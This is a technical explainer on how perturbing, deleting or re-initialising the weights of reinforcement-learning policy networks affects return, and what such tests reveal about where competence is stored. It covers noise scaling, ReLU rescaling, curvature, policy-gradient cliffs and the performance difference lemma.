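# Weight perturbation in reinforcement-learning policies and what it shows about where competence is stored

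## What a policy network is and how weight damage is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated body, and training adjusts it so that its actions bring more reward. In most current work, training adjusts a neural network, and what the agent learns is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. The number of weights ranges from a few hundred in a small network to billions in a large language model.

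Weight perturbation means changing a policy network's weights after training and measuring, without retraining, how much reward the agent still collects. Some researchers use it to compare training methods. Others use it to find out which parts of a network a skill depends on, which requires more care.

### A walking robot

In *Humanoid*, a standard task from the Gymnasium library of simulated environments, the agent has to make a two-legged body walk forward as fast as it can without falling over. At every time step it receives an *observation*, 348 numbers that describe the positions and velocities of the body parts, their masses and inertias, and the forces on them. It responds with an *action*, 17 numbers that each set the torque at one hinge in the waist, hips, knees, shoulders or elbows. The simulator then advances the simulation by 0.015 seconds and gives the agent a *reward*. The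 reward is 5 points if the torso is still at a healthy height, plus 1.25 times the forward speed, minus small penalties for strong torques and hard contacts.

An *episode* is one attempt. It ends when the torso's height leaves the range of 1 to 2 metres, or after 1,000 steps (15 seconds of simulated time). The *return* is the total reward over the episode. A robot that stood still for all 1,000 steps would earn about 5,000, so a good walker gets most of its return from staying up.

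The *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions. For an earlier release of this task, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a plain network with two hidden layers of 256 units each in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total to between −1 and 1. The last layer combines the 256 results into the torques. The network has about 167,000 weights.

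Write θ for the whole list of weights. Every setting of θ is a different policy, and its quality is the average return

J(θ) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t and E is the average over episodes. An average is necessary because the robot starts each episode in a slightly different pose, and because some policies choose their actions partly at random. J(θ) over all possible θ forms a surface, the *return landscape*. Training ends at one point on it, and a weight perturbation is a step from there to another point.

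### How training sets the weights

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared seven algorithms on Atari video games and sorted them into three families. These families also cover nearly everything in the later sections.

Policy-gradient methods sample actions from the policy and adjust its weights so that actions followed by a higher return than expected become more likely. The expected return usually comes from a second learned function, the *value function* or critic, which predicts the return from the current state. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common algorithm in this literature, also limits how much a single update can change the action probabilities.

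In value-based methods such as DQN (the deep Q-network), the network estimates the return from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so there is no separate policy. Training moves the estimates towards the rewards the agent receives.

Evolution strategies skip the derivatives of the network altogether. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, the algorithm draws n random vectors ε₁ … ε_n, runs an episode with each noisy copy θ + σε_i, records the return F_i, and updates

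θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ F_i ε_i.

Here σ is the size of the noise and α is the size of the step. The weights move in the direction of the noise that came with high returns. A genetic algorithm is a related but cruder method that keeps the best copies and mutates them again.

Salimans and colleagues put the contrast neatly. Policy gradients add noise to the actions, and evolution strategies add it to the weights. A policy from an evolution strategy has therefore lived with weight perturbation throughout its training, and anyone who compares it with a PPO policy under weight noise has to keep that in mind. (Some definitions of reinforcement learning exclude evolutionary methods. They belong here because the product is the same kind of object, a network that maps observations to actions.)

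### The regions of a network

The Humanoid network has only *fully connected* layers, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The standard Atari network works from images, so it also has three *convolutional* layers. Its input is the last four screen frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and uses the same weights at every position, so it has far fewer weights than a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs. The convolutional layers are followed by a fully connected layer and then the *output head*, which has one unit for each valid action in the game.

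Some agents also have *recurrent* connections, which act as a memory by carrying a hidden state from one time step to the next. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach for a target that they could see only through a camera. A memory of earlier frames helps when the arm blocks the camera's view of the target. The network has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent LSTM (long short-term memory) layer and an output layer. Some versions also receive joint angles and velocities, which bypass the convolutional layers and enter at the first fully connected layer. Most of these versions still depended on the camera to locate the arm, or at least could not cope with a changed image. When Dai and colleagues made the robot invisible in the image, three of the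 four kinds of agent that received joint readings almost never reached the target. The fourth, trained with randomised colours and textures, still succeeded about nine times in ten. Damage to the convolutional layers may therefore impair an agent's ability to locate its own arm as well as the target.

In an actor-critic network, where the policy and value function share most of their layers, one output gives the actions and another gives the critic's prediction. The critic's prediction only guides training, so scrambling weights that feed only that output does not reduce return, whatever those weights contain. Output heads also differ between algorithms. Some value-based agents have two parallel fully connected streams, or a large set of outputs for each action. Such and colleagues wanted to treat all their agents alike, so they added noise only to the convolutional weights, which every agent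 had in the same form. That made the comparison fair, but their curves describe damage to the visual front end and not to whole policies.

### The basic experiment

Studies follow nearly the same procedure. The experimenter freezes the trained policy, so that no further learning can repair the damage, and measures its return over many episodes. The experimenter then changes the weights by a known amount, runs the altered policy for many more episodes, and repeats this with new changes of the same size and with larger ones. The result is a curve of return against size of change. *Sensitivity* is the loss of return caused by a change of a stated kind and size.

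Results vary by chance with both the episodes and the particular noise drawn, so these tests need many runs. Lehman and colleagues averaged each intact Humanoid policy's return over 1,000 episodes. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of it and ran each copy 100 times, for a total of 100,000 episodes per policy at each noise size. Their score is the median copy's return divided by the intact policy's return, so 0.5 means the typical copy performs half as well. They also picked policies whose intact returns were all about 6,000, so that a difference in skill would not be mistaken for a difference in tolerance to noise.

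In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) ran the newest full version of the experiment, on tasks from balancing a pole to physics puzzles, with networks of a few hundred to more than a million weights. Their main setup used eight noise sizes, from 0.001 to 3 times the size of the weights, with 64 noisy copies at each. They counted failures instead of taking an average. The *width* of a solution is the noise size at which half the copies no longer solve the task. They measured width only around policies that solved the task, because a failed policy is surrounded by "a plateau of failure", where noise changes nothing, so the policy looks extremely tolerant.

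The same curve exists for agents built on language models, with the share of tasks completed in place of return. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) reports that some training methods hold up better than others over much of the range, but every method can collapse once the perturbation is strong enough. When the experimenters stored the weights at only four bits each, success on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, fell to single digits, and differences between policies there carried little information. Very small perturbations are no better for comparison because no policy loses much, so intermediate ones are the most useful.

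### Four kinds of change

The simplest way to change the weights is to add *noise*, a random number for each weight in the network or in one region of it. This shows how precisely training had to set those weights. A policy that still performs well under large noise sits on a broad, flat part of the return landscape, while one that fails under slight noise sits on a narrow peak, at least in most directions. The qualification is needed because a random draw gives little information about any particular direction.

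A *chosen change* fills that gap by testing whether the policy is fragile along a direction the experimenter picks. This might be the direction in which the return falls fastest, or the one in which training was heading. Nisioti and colleagues repeated their width measurement along the updates that each gradient-based method had actually made. They reasoned that such a learner never moves in random directions, so it could have more room to move than random noise suggests.

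*Deletion* means setting weights to zero, or silencing whole units, to see whether the policy can do without them. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) tested PPO policies that walk, hop and run. They deleted all weights smaller than a threshold, all weights larger than it, or only those in a narrow band around it, and subtracted the intact policy's return from the damaged policy's. Deleting the small weights greatly lowered the return at every threshold, while deleting the large ones raised it at some thresholds. Most of the weights in these networks are small, so deleting those below even a low threshold removes most of the network. The loss from deleting small weights may therefore be due to their number rather than their size.

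Zero is not always a neutral value, either. Dai and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network relies on a constant offset from a recurrent layer's hidden state, setting that state to zero does damage even when the agent doesn't use its memory. They recommend holding the hidden state at its average. A drop in performance then means the agent needed the state to *change* over time.

*Re-initialisation* replaces one layer's trained weights with their values from before training or with new random ones. Unlike a deleted layer, the layer still passes signals on, but it loses everything it learned in training. This tests whether the policy needs what that layer learned. Dai and colleagues, who adopted the method from work on image classifiers, also used weights saved partway through training, which showed roughly when each layer had acquired what the policy needed from it.

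All four act on the network. Ul Abdeen and Jin also ran a different test that disturbed what the agent observes, leaving the weights intact but giving the robot false readings.

### Competence, and the question of where it lies

Raw return is a poor measure of what damage destroys. In Gymnasium, the flat two-legged robot in Walker2D earns 1 point for each upright step, while the robot in Humanoid earns 5, so a loss of 500 points means different things in the two tasks. Dividing the damaged policy's return by its original return can also mislead. Humanoid gives a few points even to a robot that falls immediately, so a ruined policy still scores above zero. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the policy loses a point at every step and scores −500 if the car never arrives. If damage lowers a trained policy's score from −100 to −500, the ratio is 5, which wrongly suggests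 that the policy became five times better.

The remedy is to measure from the score of an agent that has learned nothing. In what follows, *competence* is the return a trained policy earns above that of a random or untrained policy on the same task. On a common scale it is

(J(θ) − J₀) / (J* − J₀),

where J₀ is the return without learning and J* is the return of a good reference policy. Nisioti and colleagues use this form, with the untrained network as 0 and the best method's average as 1, and count a task as solved at 0.5 or more. A damaged policy can fall below 0, since some ways of acting are worse than acting at random.

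The zero point, J₀, also has to be chosen. Such and colleagues set it at the score of random play, and excluded three games from one comparison because at least one algorithm had scored below that before any damage. An untrained network can give a different baseline. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, networks with randomly perturbed weights tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, so the two baselines can differ widely in games that reward or punish varied actions. Dai and colleagues gave the arm 20 steps to reach the target, instead of the 100 it had in training, so that it would seldom get there by chance.

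Once competence is defined, the experiment can measure how much of it the network loses when a given region is changed in a given way. Dai and colleagues reasonably read a large drop after the removal of one unit as a sign that the unit is by itself very important to the task. But a large drop does not by itself show that the ability is *stored* in the damaged region. Every torque in the Humanoid network passes through the last layer, so zeroing that layer would leave the robot limp even if all the knowledge of how to walk were in the layers before it. A small drop is ambiguous too, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job. The following sections examine whether, and under what conditions, a large loss of return after damage to a region shows that the ability lies there.

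## How large a change is, and in which direction

To compare how well two policies, or two layers of one policy, tolerate damage, an experimenter has to damage both equally. "Equally" can reasonably be defined in several ways, and the choice can reverse the result. The direction of a change matters as well as its size, because the weights of a large network can change in far more directions than random noise can sample.

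### Three meanings of equal noise

The simplest choice is a fixed *absolute size*, which means adding random noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. Noise of σ = 0.02 changes weights by about 20% if they are typically around 0.1, but by only 2% if they are around 1. Training methods produce weights of very different sizes. Nisioti and colleagues found that weights could drift by orders of magnitude under a genetic algorithm, further than under PPO, so a σ that badly disturbs a PPO policy might hardly affect an evolved one.

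The usual remedy is noise of a fixed size *relative to the weights*. Nisioti and colleagues draw a random direction for each layer and set its length to a chosen fraction of the length of that layer's weight vector. (The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, mapped the return landscapes of 27 tasks and scaled the noise separately for each unit. They took this method, *filter normalisation*, from work on image classifiers. If θ_ij holds the incoming weights of unit j in layer i, and d_ij is the random vector drawn for them, the noise is

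d_ij · ‖θ_ij‖ / ‖d_ij‖,

so a unit with large incoming weights gets large noise.

The experiments in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* multiply the output of each hidden unit in the language model's feed-forward layers by a separate random factor, 1 + ξ. This has the same effect as multiplying all of that unit's outgoing weights by that factor.

A relative scale also makes different kinds of damage comparable. On WebShop, an agent trained without any noise completed 57% of the tasks when intact, 19% under multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 12% with a random 5% of the units silenced. Losses of a similar order are unsurprising, because the noise amounts on average to 0.20², or 4%, of the squared length of the units' outputs, and silencing 5% of the units removes about 5% of it.

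A third choice is an equal *change in actions*. For a small change δ in the weights, the action in state s changes by roughly M(s)δ, where the matrix M(s) holds the derivative of each component of the action with respect to each weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which adapts a proof by Lee and Yoon (2025), uses this relation to convert between the size of a weight change and the size of an action change. If the weights change by at most E, the action changes by at most about ‖M‖E, where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. Two policies may cope equally well with wrong actions but differ in their tolerance of weight noise because one has a larger ‖M‖.

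Matching perturbations by how much they change the actions removes that difference. It also removes much of what weight perturbation is meant to measure, which is how precisely training had to set the weights. The result then mostly reflects how much the actions can change before performance drops. The experimenter must also choose the states in which to compare the actions, and a damaged policy may soon reach states that the intact one never visited.

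### Rescaling a ReLU network

Many policy networks use *ReLU* units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Multiplying the total by 10 therefore multiplies the output by exactly 10:

max(0, 10z) = 10 · max(0, z).

Multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times as large for every observation. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then gives the next layer exactly the input it received before, so the policy's actions in every state and its return stay the same.

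The sensitivity to fixed noise differs. Suppose the unit's output is 1, its single outgoing weight is 1, and its input vector has length 1. Noise of σ = 0.02 on the outgoing weight disturbs the signal to the next layer by about 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Noise on the incoming weights disturbs the unit's output by about 0.02, and the outgoing weight of 1 passes that on unchanged. Together the two errors come to about 0.028.

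After the rescaling, the unit's output is 10 and its outgoing weight is 0.1. Noise on the outgoing weight now causes an error of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and noise on the incoming weights causes an error of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The total error is about 0.2, seven times what it was before the rescaling, even though the rescaling itself does not change the policy's behavior.

This rescaling matters for any claim about where competence is stored. Applying it to every unit in a layer reduces the effect of fixed noise in that layer on the signal to a tenth, and makes the effect of fixed noise in the next layer ten times as large. An experimenter comparing the two layers could therefore rank them in opposite orders in the original network and the rescaled copy, even though no competence has moved between them.

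Relative noise helps, but its common versions only partly correct for rescaling. Scaling the noise to a whole layer cancels a rescaling only if all the units in that layer share the same factor. Filter normalisation has the same limit. It adjusts the noise on a unit's incoming weights to match the rescaling, but the noise on an outgoing weight depends on the length of the vector of *all* the weights entering the next unit, which barely changes when one weight among many is rescaled. Noise proportional to each individual weight has the same effect after any such rescaling, as does the multiplicative noise in the language-model experiments. However, a weight of zero then gets no noise, even if a small change to it would matter.

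Networks with tanh units, such as the Humanoid policies of Lehman and colleagues, lack this symmetry because multiplying a unit's input by 10 doesn't multiply its output by 10. An input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.46, and an input of 5 gives 0.9999. Dividing 0.9999 by 10 gives about 0.1 instead of 0.46, so the rescaled policy acts differently. The symmetry nearly holds for inputs very close to zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. Nisioti and colleagues used ReLU for classic control tasks and MiniGrid, and tanh for HalfCheetah and the physics puzzles.

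Even with tanh units, the scale of the output layer is arbitrary if the agent always takes the action with the highest score. Multiplying the whole layer by 10 changes no decision, but it makes noise of a fixed size ten times smaller relative to the layer's weights. A policy can therefore look robust just because its scores are large.

### What small random noise measures

For small changes, a short calculation shows what the average loss under random noise depends on. Let g be the slope of the return landscape at the trained weights, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then, for a small change δ,

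J(θ + δ) ≈ J(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Now let every entry of δ be an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and take the average. The slope term vanishes, because each draw is as likely to go uphill as downhill. Written out, the curvature term is half the sum of H_ij δ_i δ_j over all pairs of weights. The average of δ_i δ_j is zero for two different weights and σ² when i = j, so only the diagonal of the matrix survives:

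average change in return ≈ (σ²/2) · trace(H),

where the *trace* is the sum of the diagonal entries. It also equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a special set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. Near a peak most of these curvatures are negative, so noise lowers the return.

In the Humanoid network, with 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, the factor σ²/2 is 0.0002. If noise of that size cost a policy 600 of its 6,000 points, the trace would be about −3,000,000, an average of −18 per weight. (The loss of 600 is an invented figure.)

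When noise is confined to one layer, the formula sums over that layer's weights alone, so perturbing a layer with more weights may reduce the return more just because the sum has more terms. The formula also has no terms linking one layer to another, so under small random noise the layers' average losses add up to the loss for the whole network, even when the layers depend heavily on each other. They usually do. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) point out in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* that the weights of different layers in a multi-layer policy multiply each other, so their effects on the return cannot be separated.

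If the noise is proportional to each weight θ_i, the sum becomes (σ²/2) · Σ θ_i² H_ii. This is why rescaling doesn't change the effect of proportional noise. Making a weight ten times larger multiplies θ_i² by 100 and divides the curvature H_ii by 100, so their product stays the same.

The estimate holds only if the return falls off smoothly, without sudden drops, at the scale of the noise. It also gives the mean loss, whereas Lehman and colleagues report the median.

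### Random and aligned directions

The trace is a sum, so it doesn't show whether a few entries are very large. With 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √167,000, or 8.2, but it typically moves the policy by only 0.02 along any one direction fixed in advance. A change of the same length made entirely along that direction moves the policy 8.2, about 409 times as far. The effect on return would be about 409 times as large if return changed linearly with distance, and about 409², or 167,000, times as large if return fell quadratically from a peak. In the quadratic case, the policy would have no more return to lose long before the effect grew that large.

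Two policies can have landscapes with the same trace, −3,000,000, but very different curvature. Suppose the first has a curvature of −18 in every direction, while the second has −30,000 in 100 directions and zero in the rest. Random noise of σ = 0.02 lowers the score of either policy by 600 points on average. A deliberate change to the first policy must have a length of about 8.2 to do the same damage, whatever its direction. For the second, a length of 0.2 along one of the 100 steep directions is enough, because ½ × 30,000 × 0.2² = 600. That change is about 41 times smaller, but the average score over noisy copies doesn't reveal the difference. The spread between copies might, since its standard deviation is about 2 points for the first policy and 85 for the second if the slope is zero, but ordinary variation between episodes could easily hide this.

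Pictures of the landscape have the same weakness. A common method is to draw two random directions through the trained weights and plot the return over the plane they span. Hämäläinen and colleagues tested how faithfully such slices show *ill-conditioning*, the case in which a landscape is much steeper in some directions than in others. They used the simple cost function

f(x) = (x₁² + … + x_k²) + ε(x_{k+1}² + … + x_d²),

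which is steep in k directions and, for a small ε, almost flat in the other d − k. The true ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is 1/ε. The ratio visible in a slice can never exceed the true one, and it is usually smaller, because a random plane mixes steep and flat directions. The picture is most accurate when k is very small. With a larger number of steep directions, the contours look close to circular even if most of the space is completely flat.

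Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that random slices detect elongation with low sensitivity and high specificity. Elongation that appears in a slice is real, but a hill that looks round may be a long, thin ridge. Their slices around a PPO policy with more than two million weights, trained to control a simulated humanoid, looked smooth and fairly round, so by their analysis the steepness of the worst directions remains unknown. They suggest plotting along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues instead, but note that finding these takes a lot of computation for big policies.

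An older result from image classification shows that chosen changes to a network's weights can do far more damage than random ones. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, flipping 13 chosen bits out of the 93 million that stored the weights cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of blind guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%. The two sets of flips were not matched for the size of the change they made to the weights, and some bits alter their weight far more than others, so the gap is due to size as well as direction. Still, the network's tolerance of random flips did not predict its response to the chosen ones.

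### Cliffs along the policy gradient

The directions that matter most in practice are those in which training moves the weights. Sullivan and colleagues compared these with random directions for policies trained with PPO on five classic control tasks, ten simulated-robot tasks and twelve Atari games.

They first measured random slices. For each task, they took the best policy from training, chose two filter-normalised random directions, and in most cases measured the return on a 31 by 31 grid, with at least 200,000 steps of play at each point. Easy tasks such as CartPole produced broad hills that often filled the plot. Atari games that rarely give rewards produced landscapes that were mostly flat, or so noisy that the variation between episodes exceeded the average return. For four of the tasks, they repeated the procedure with 18 newly trained agents each, and the landscapes looked very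 similar every time. They set the axis ranges by hand for each task, so the widths of hills in different plots cannot be compared by eye.

They then estimated the policy gradient, the direction in which the return should rise fastest, from a million steps of play. They followed it in a straight line from checkpoints saved throughout training. Often the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then collapsed. Sullivan and colleagues call such a drop a *cliff* if the return falls by at least half within a distance of 0.04 and the fall covers at least a quarter of the range of returns seen in that task. The second condition excludes drops that are only measurement noise. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every task, and the most extreme were in easy tasks such as CartPole and the inverted double pendulum.

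Scale is a problem here too, as Sullivan and colleagues admit, because any slope looks like a cliff if the plot covers a large enough distance. They gave every gradient a length of 1, whereas a filter-normalised random direction is as long as the network's whole weight vector, so the two axes of their comparison plots have different units. In the inverted double pendulum, however, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction, and that difference does not depend on the units.

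Their better evidence comes from training 12 checkpoints in front of a cliff and 12 others for another 2,048 steps each, either with PPO or with A2C, an older policy-gradient method that doesn't limit how far an update can change the policy. They measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after, ten times per checkpoint, under eight combinations of settings. Some combinations used large steps to make sure the update reached the cliff. At the cliffs, A2C lost return on average under all eight combinations, by 0.3% to 8.5%. At the other checkpoints, it gained return under seven of the eight, by up to 4.4%. The cliffs are therefore not just a product of how the plots were drawn.

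PPO's average return changed by no more than 0.4% at either kind of checkpoint. Sullivan and colleagues take this as support for the popular view that PPO works well because it avoids cliffs. That may be right, but the return could also have barely changed because PPO took very small steps. Sullivan and colleagues did not isolate which part of PPO was responsible.

### A few steep directions

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers a likely reason for the cliffs. The study covers PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that reuses old experience and rewards varied actions) on twelve simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each. The experimenters estimated the Hessian of the policy's training loss from up to a million recorded steps. A few of its eigenvalues were large and the rest were near zero, so the loss curved sharply in a few directions and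 hardly at all in the others.

They then asked how much of the policy gradient lies in those few directions. Let P be the projection onto the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The share of the gradient g that lies among them is

‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖²,

which is 1 if the gradient lies entirely within them and 0 if it lies entirely outside. The PPO policies had around 5,000 weights, so 100 directions make up about 2% of the space, and a random vector would have a share of about 0.02. The SAC policies had around 70,000 weights, which gives 0.0014. The actual gradients had far higher shares in both cases, though the figure varied with the task and the stage of training, and with PPO's settings. The steep directions also changed slowly. Those found after 100,000 steps of training still overlapped considerably with those found 400,000 steps later.

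The geometry of a quadratic hill explains some of this. If the peak is at θ*, the slope at θ is H(θ − θ*), so each component of the distance to the peak is multiplied by the curvature in its direction. The steep directions therefore dominate the gradient even when the policy is equally far from the peak in all directions. A step along the gradient then moves mostly across a narrow ridge, and a step that is too long lands on the far side. This fits the cliffs well, but the link is unproven because the study measured the curvature of the training loss, while Sullivan and colleagues measured return. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* argues that the two should usually go together, since policy-gradient methods need that connection to work.

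Random noise mostly moves the weights in directions that have little effect. In a PPO policy with 5,000 weights, about 98% of the noise's squared length falls outside the 100 steepest directions. A steep direction may also combine small changes to many layers, each harmless alone. A test that damages one layer at a time will miss such a direction.

Some evidence doesn't show such a large gap between random and aligned changes. Nisioti and colleagues found that PPO's solutions were about as wide along PPO's own updates as in random directions. Solutions from ReDo-PPO, a variant that resets inactive units during training, were about twice as wide along its updates as in random directions. On the quadratic picture, solutions should be narrower along the updates. Several things could explain the difference. Some of their policies were tiny, and with 371 weights, as in their MountainCar network,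 an aligned change moves only about 19 times as far as random noise along a given direction, rather than 409 times. PPO's updates also contain sampling noise, so they differ from a precise gradient at the final weights. Finally, they measured width by whether the policy still solved the task, and a policy can keep solving it for some distance while its return falls.

Experiments on large language-model agents suggest that both the direction and the size of a perturbation matter. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* reports that perturbations towards higher loss during training made task performance collapse, while random ones of the same magnitude did substantial but lesser harm. It also plots the success rate over two random directions and shows sharp drops for the agent trained without noise, so random directions are evidently not always safe if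 the noise is large enough.

### Does sharpness describe the function?

If rescaling can change a policy's sharpness without changing its behaviour, sharpness may only reflect how the policy is parameterised. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 to the popular idea that flat solutions generalise better to new data, and researchers have since tried to build measures that avoid it.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces ordinary distance between weight settings with a distance based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the network's output probabilities. A policy's outputs are actions, so this is a version of the "equal change in actions" rule for very small changes. Another approach multiplies each derivative by its weight, so that a factor of 10 in one cancels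 a factor of 10 in the other, as with proportional noise. The Fisher–Rao norm and Relative Flatness, two measures from work on classifiers, do this.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used these two measures to test whether sharpness is still informative once rescaling can no longer distort it. In their cleanest experiment, small networks learned to separate the points of two circles, one inside the other. The researchers moved the circles closer together in steps and trained 100 networks at each distance. Every network classified all the test points correctly, so none had just memorised its training data. Sharpness still rose as the gap narrowed. The networks had to draw a finer boundary, which left less room for error in the weights.

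Mason-Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger experiments, on standard image classifiers, though it varied between settings. Networks trained with common techniques against overfitting often ended up sharper than those trained without them, and still did better on new images. The researchers argue that sharpness reflects how complex or exacting the learned function is, and do not claim that it is good in itself.

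Sharpness can therefore reflect the function a network computes, provided the measure is unaffected by rescaling. This evidence comes from classifiers, but HalfCheetah is a plausible example in reinforcement learning. In the version Nisioti and colleagues used, a simulated runner earns the most reward by holding one speed and earns less if it runs faster or slower. They found that PPO and its variants reached higher returns than evolution strategies on this task. They suggest that the good solutions are narrow peaks, which gradient steps can climb but evolution strategies smooth over. If so, a policy that holds the right speed may be more fragile than a mediocre one because the task leaves it less room for error, regardless of where in the network the skill is stored.

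## How a small change in weights ends an episode

A policy acts hundreds of times in an episode, and each action changes what it observes next. Damaged weights alter each action slightly, and the loss of return depends on whether the agent can recover from these small errors. It recovers in some tasks, but in others a single error makes the robot fall, so the episode ends and the agent earns no more reward.

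### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula links the change in return to individual actions. Most researchers take it from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work. The version for episodes of limited length suits a 1,000-step walk, and Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) leaves it to students as an exercise.

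Let θ be the intact weights and θ′ the damaged ones. V_t(s) is the average return that the intact policy would still collect from state s at step t. Q_t(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and the intact policy then takes over. Their difference, A_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s), is the *advantage* of the action, which is negative for a mistake. The lemma is

J(θ′) − J(θ) = E′[A₀(s₀, a₀) + A₁(s₁, a₁) + … + A_T(s_T, a_T)],

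where E′ is the average over episodes run with the damaged policy.

To prove this, we run the damaged policy and add V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t) to the reward r_t at each step. Over an episode the added terms cancel, except for −V₀(s₀), which averages −J(θ), so the total averages J(θ′) − J(θ). Given s_t and a_t, r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) averages Q_t(s_t, a_t), so each step contributes on average its advantage, Q_t(s_t, a_t) − V_t(s_t).

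A Humanoid policy that earns 6,000 points over 1,000 steps earns about 6 per step. If a slightly wrong torque at step 200 makes a fall unavoidable, its advantage is about −4,800, because the intact policy would have earned that much over the remaining 800 steps. The same torque error at a steadier moment of the stride might have an advantage close to zero. The advantage formula doesn't include the size of the change in the action.

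The states in the formula are those that the *damaged* policy reaches. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a mirror-image version, which uses the intact policy's states and the damaged policy's Q-values. Taking both from the intact policy gives only an approximation for small changes. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". An experimenter who compares the two policies' actions only along the intact policy's path can find them nearly identical and miss most of the loss.

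### A survival example

Suppose that damage gives a walking robot a chance p of falling at each step, and that the robot would otherwise never fall. It completes a 1,000-step episode with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The table shows the results for a policy that earns 6 points per step. The last column is for a hypothetical task in which a mistake loses only the 6 points for the step where it happens.

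| Extra chance of falling per step | Complete episodes | Average return | Average return in the forgiving task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 5,710 | 5,999 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 3,794 | 5,994 |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 1,192 | 5,970 |

In the bottom row, the robot acts safely on 99.5% of steps but loses four fifths of its return. In the forgiving task, the same mistakes reduce the return by half a percent. The loss also depends on episode length. A robot with p = 0.005 would complete 61% of episodes if they lasted only 100 steps.

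A walking policy is far more likely to fall at some moments in a stride than at others. A policy without randomness that starts from a fixed pose in a deterministic simulator falls either in every episode or in none, depending on the exact values of its weights.

### Noisy neighbourhoods

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues studied this deterministic case in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023). They used simulated robots in Brax, a fast physics simulator, and three training algorithms: PPO, SAC and TD3 (a relative of SAC that learns a policy without randomness). They took 10 checkpoints from each of 20 training runs per algorithm, giving 600 policies. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, gave each copy one more training update on a different random batch of data, and ran it for 1,000 steps from the same starting state. The returns of the 1,000 copies form the *post-update return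 distribution*. Since the policy, the simulator and the starting state were all fixed, any spread in the returns came from the weights.

Many policies had the same average return after an update but very different spreads. Rahn and colleagues call the area around a policy with a wide spread a *noisy neighbourhood*. They measured bad outcomes by the share of copies whose return fell below half of the most common value. This *left-tail probability* was zero or tiny for many policies but reached roughly 10% for others. Two SAC policies for Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned similar returns but moved differently. The one in the noisy neighbourhood had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed, while the other hopped upright, more slowly and very steadily.

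To see how the failures happened, the researchers picked ten failure-prone TD3 policies in each task. For each policy, they took one successful run and one failed run from its copies and compared the total reward over time. The two totals rose at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep. In Walker2D, the misstep ended the episode. HalfCheetah doesn't end episodes this way, so the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and ran as well as before. The failing copies had kept nearly all of their general ability to walk or run, but they had taken a few actions with very large negative advantages.

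The robots' returns also had long lower tails from other starting states. Returns from PPO policies for four Atari games varied considerably after a single update too, although their distributions had different shapes.

Rahn and colleagues also mixed the weights of two policies, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α moving from 0 to 1. When both policies came from the same training run, the return stayed high throughout, even when the policies were more than 100,000 training steps apart and the path led from a noisy neighbourhood to a quiet one. When they came from different runs, the mixtures typically passed through a wide region of very low return. To check this, the researchers tested 500 pairs of each kind per task, with 100 mixtures per pair and a little random noise added, and counted how often the return fell below a tenth of the worse policy's return. This happened far less often when both policies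 came from the same run.

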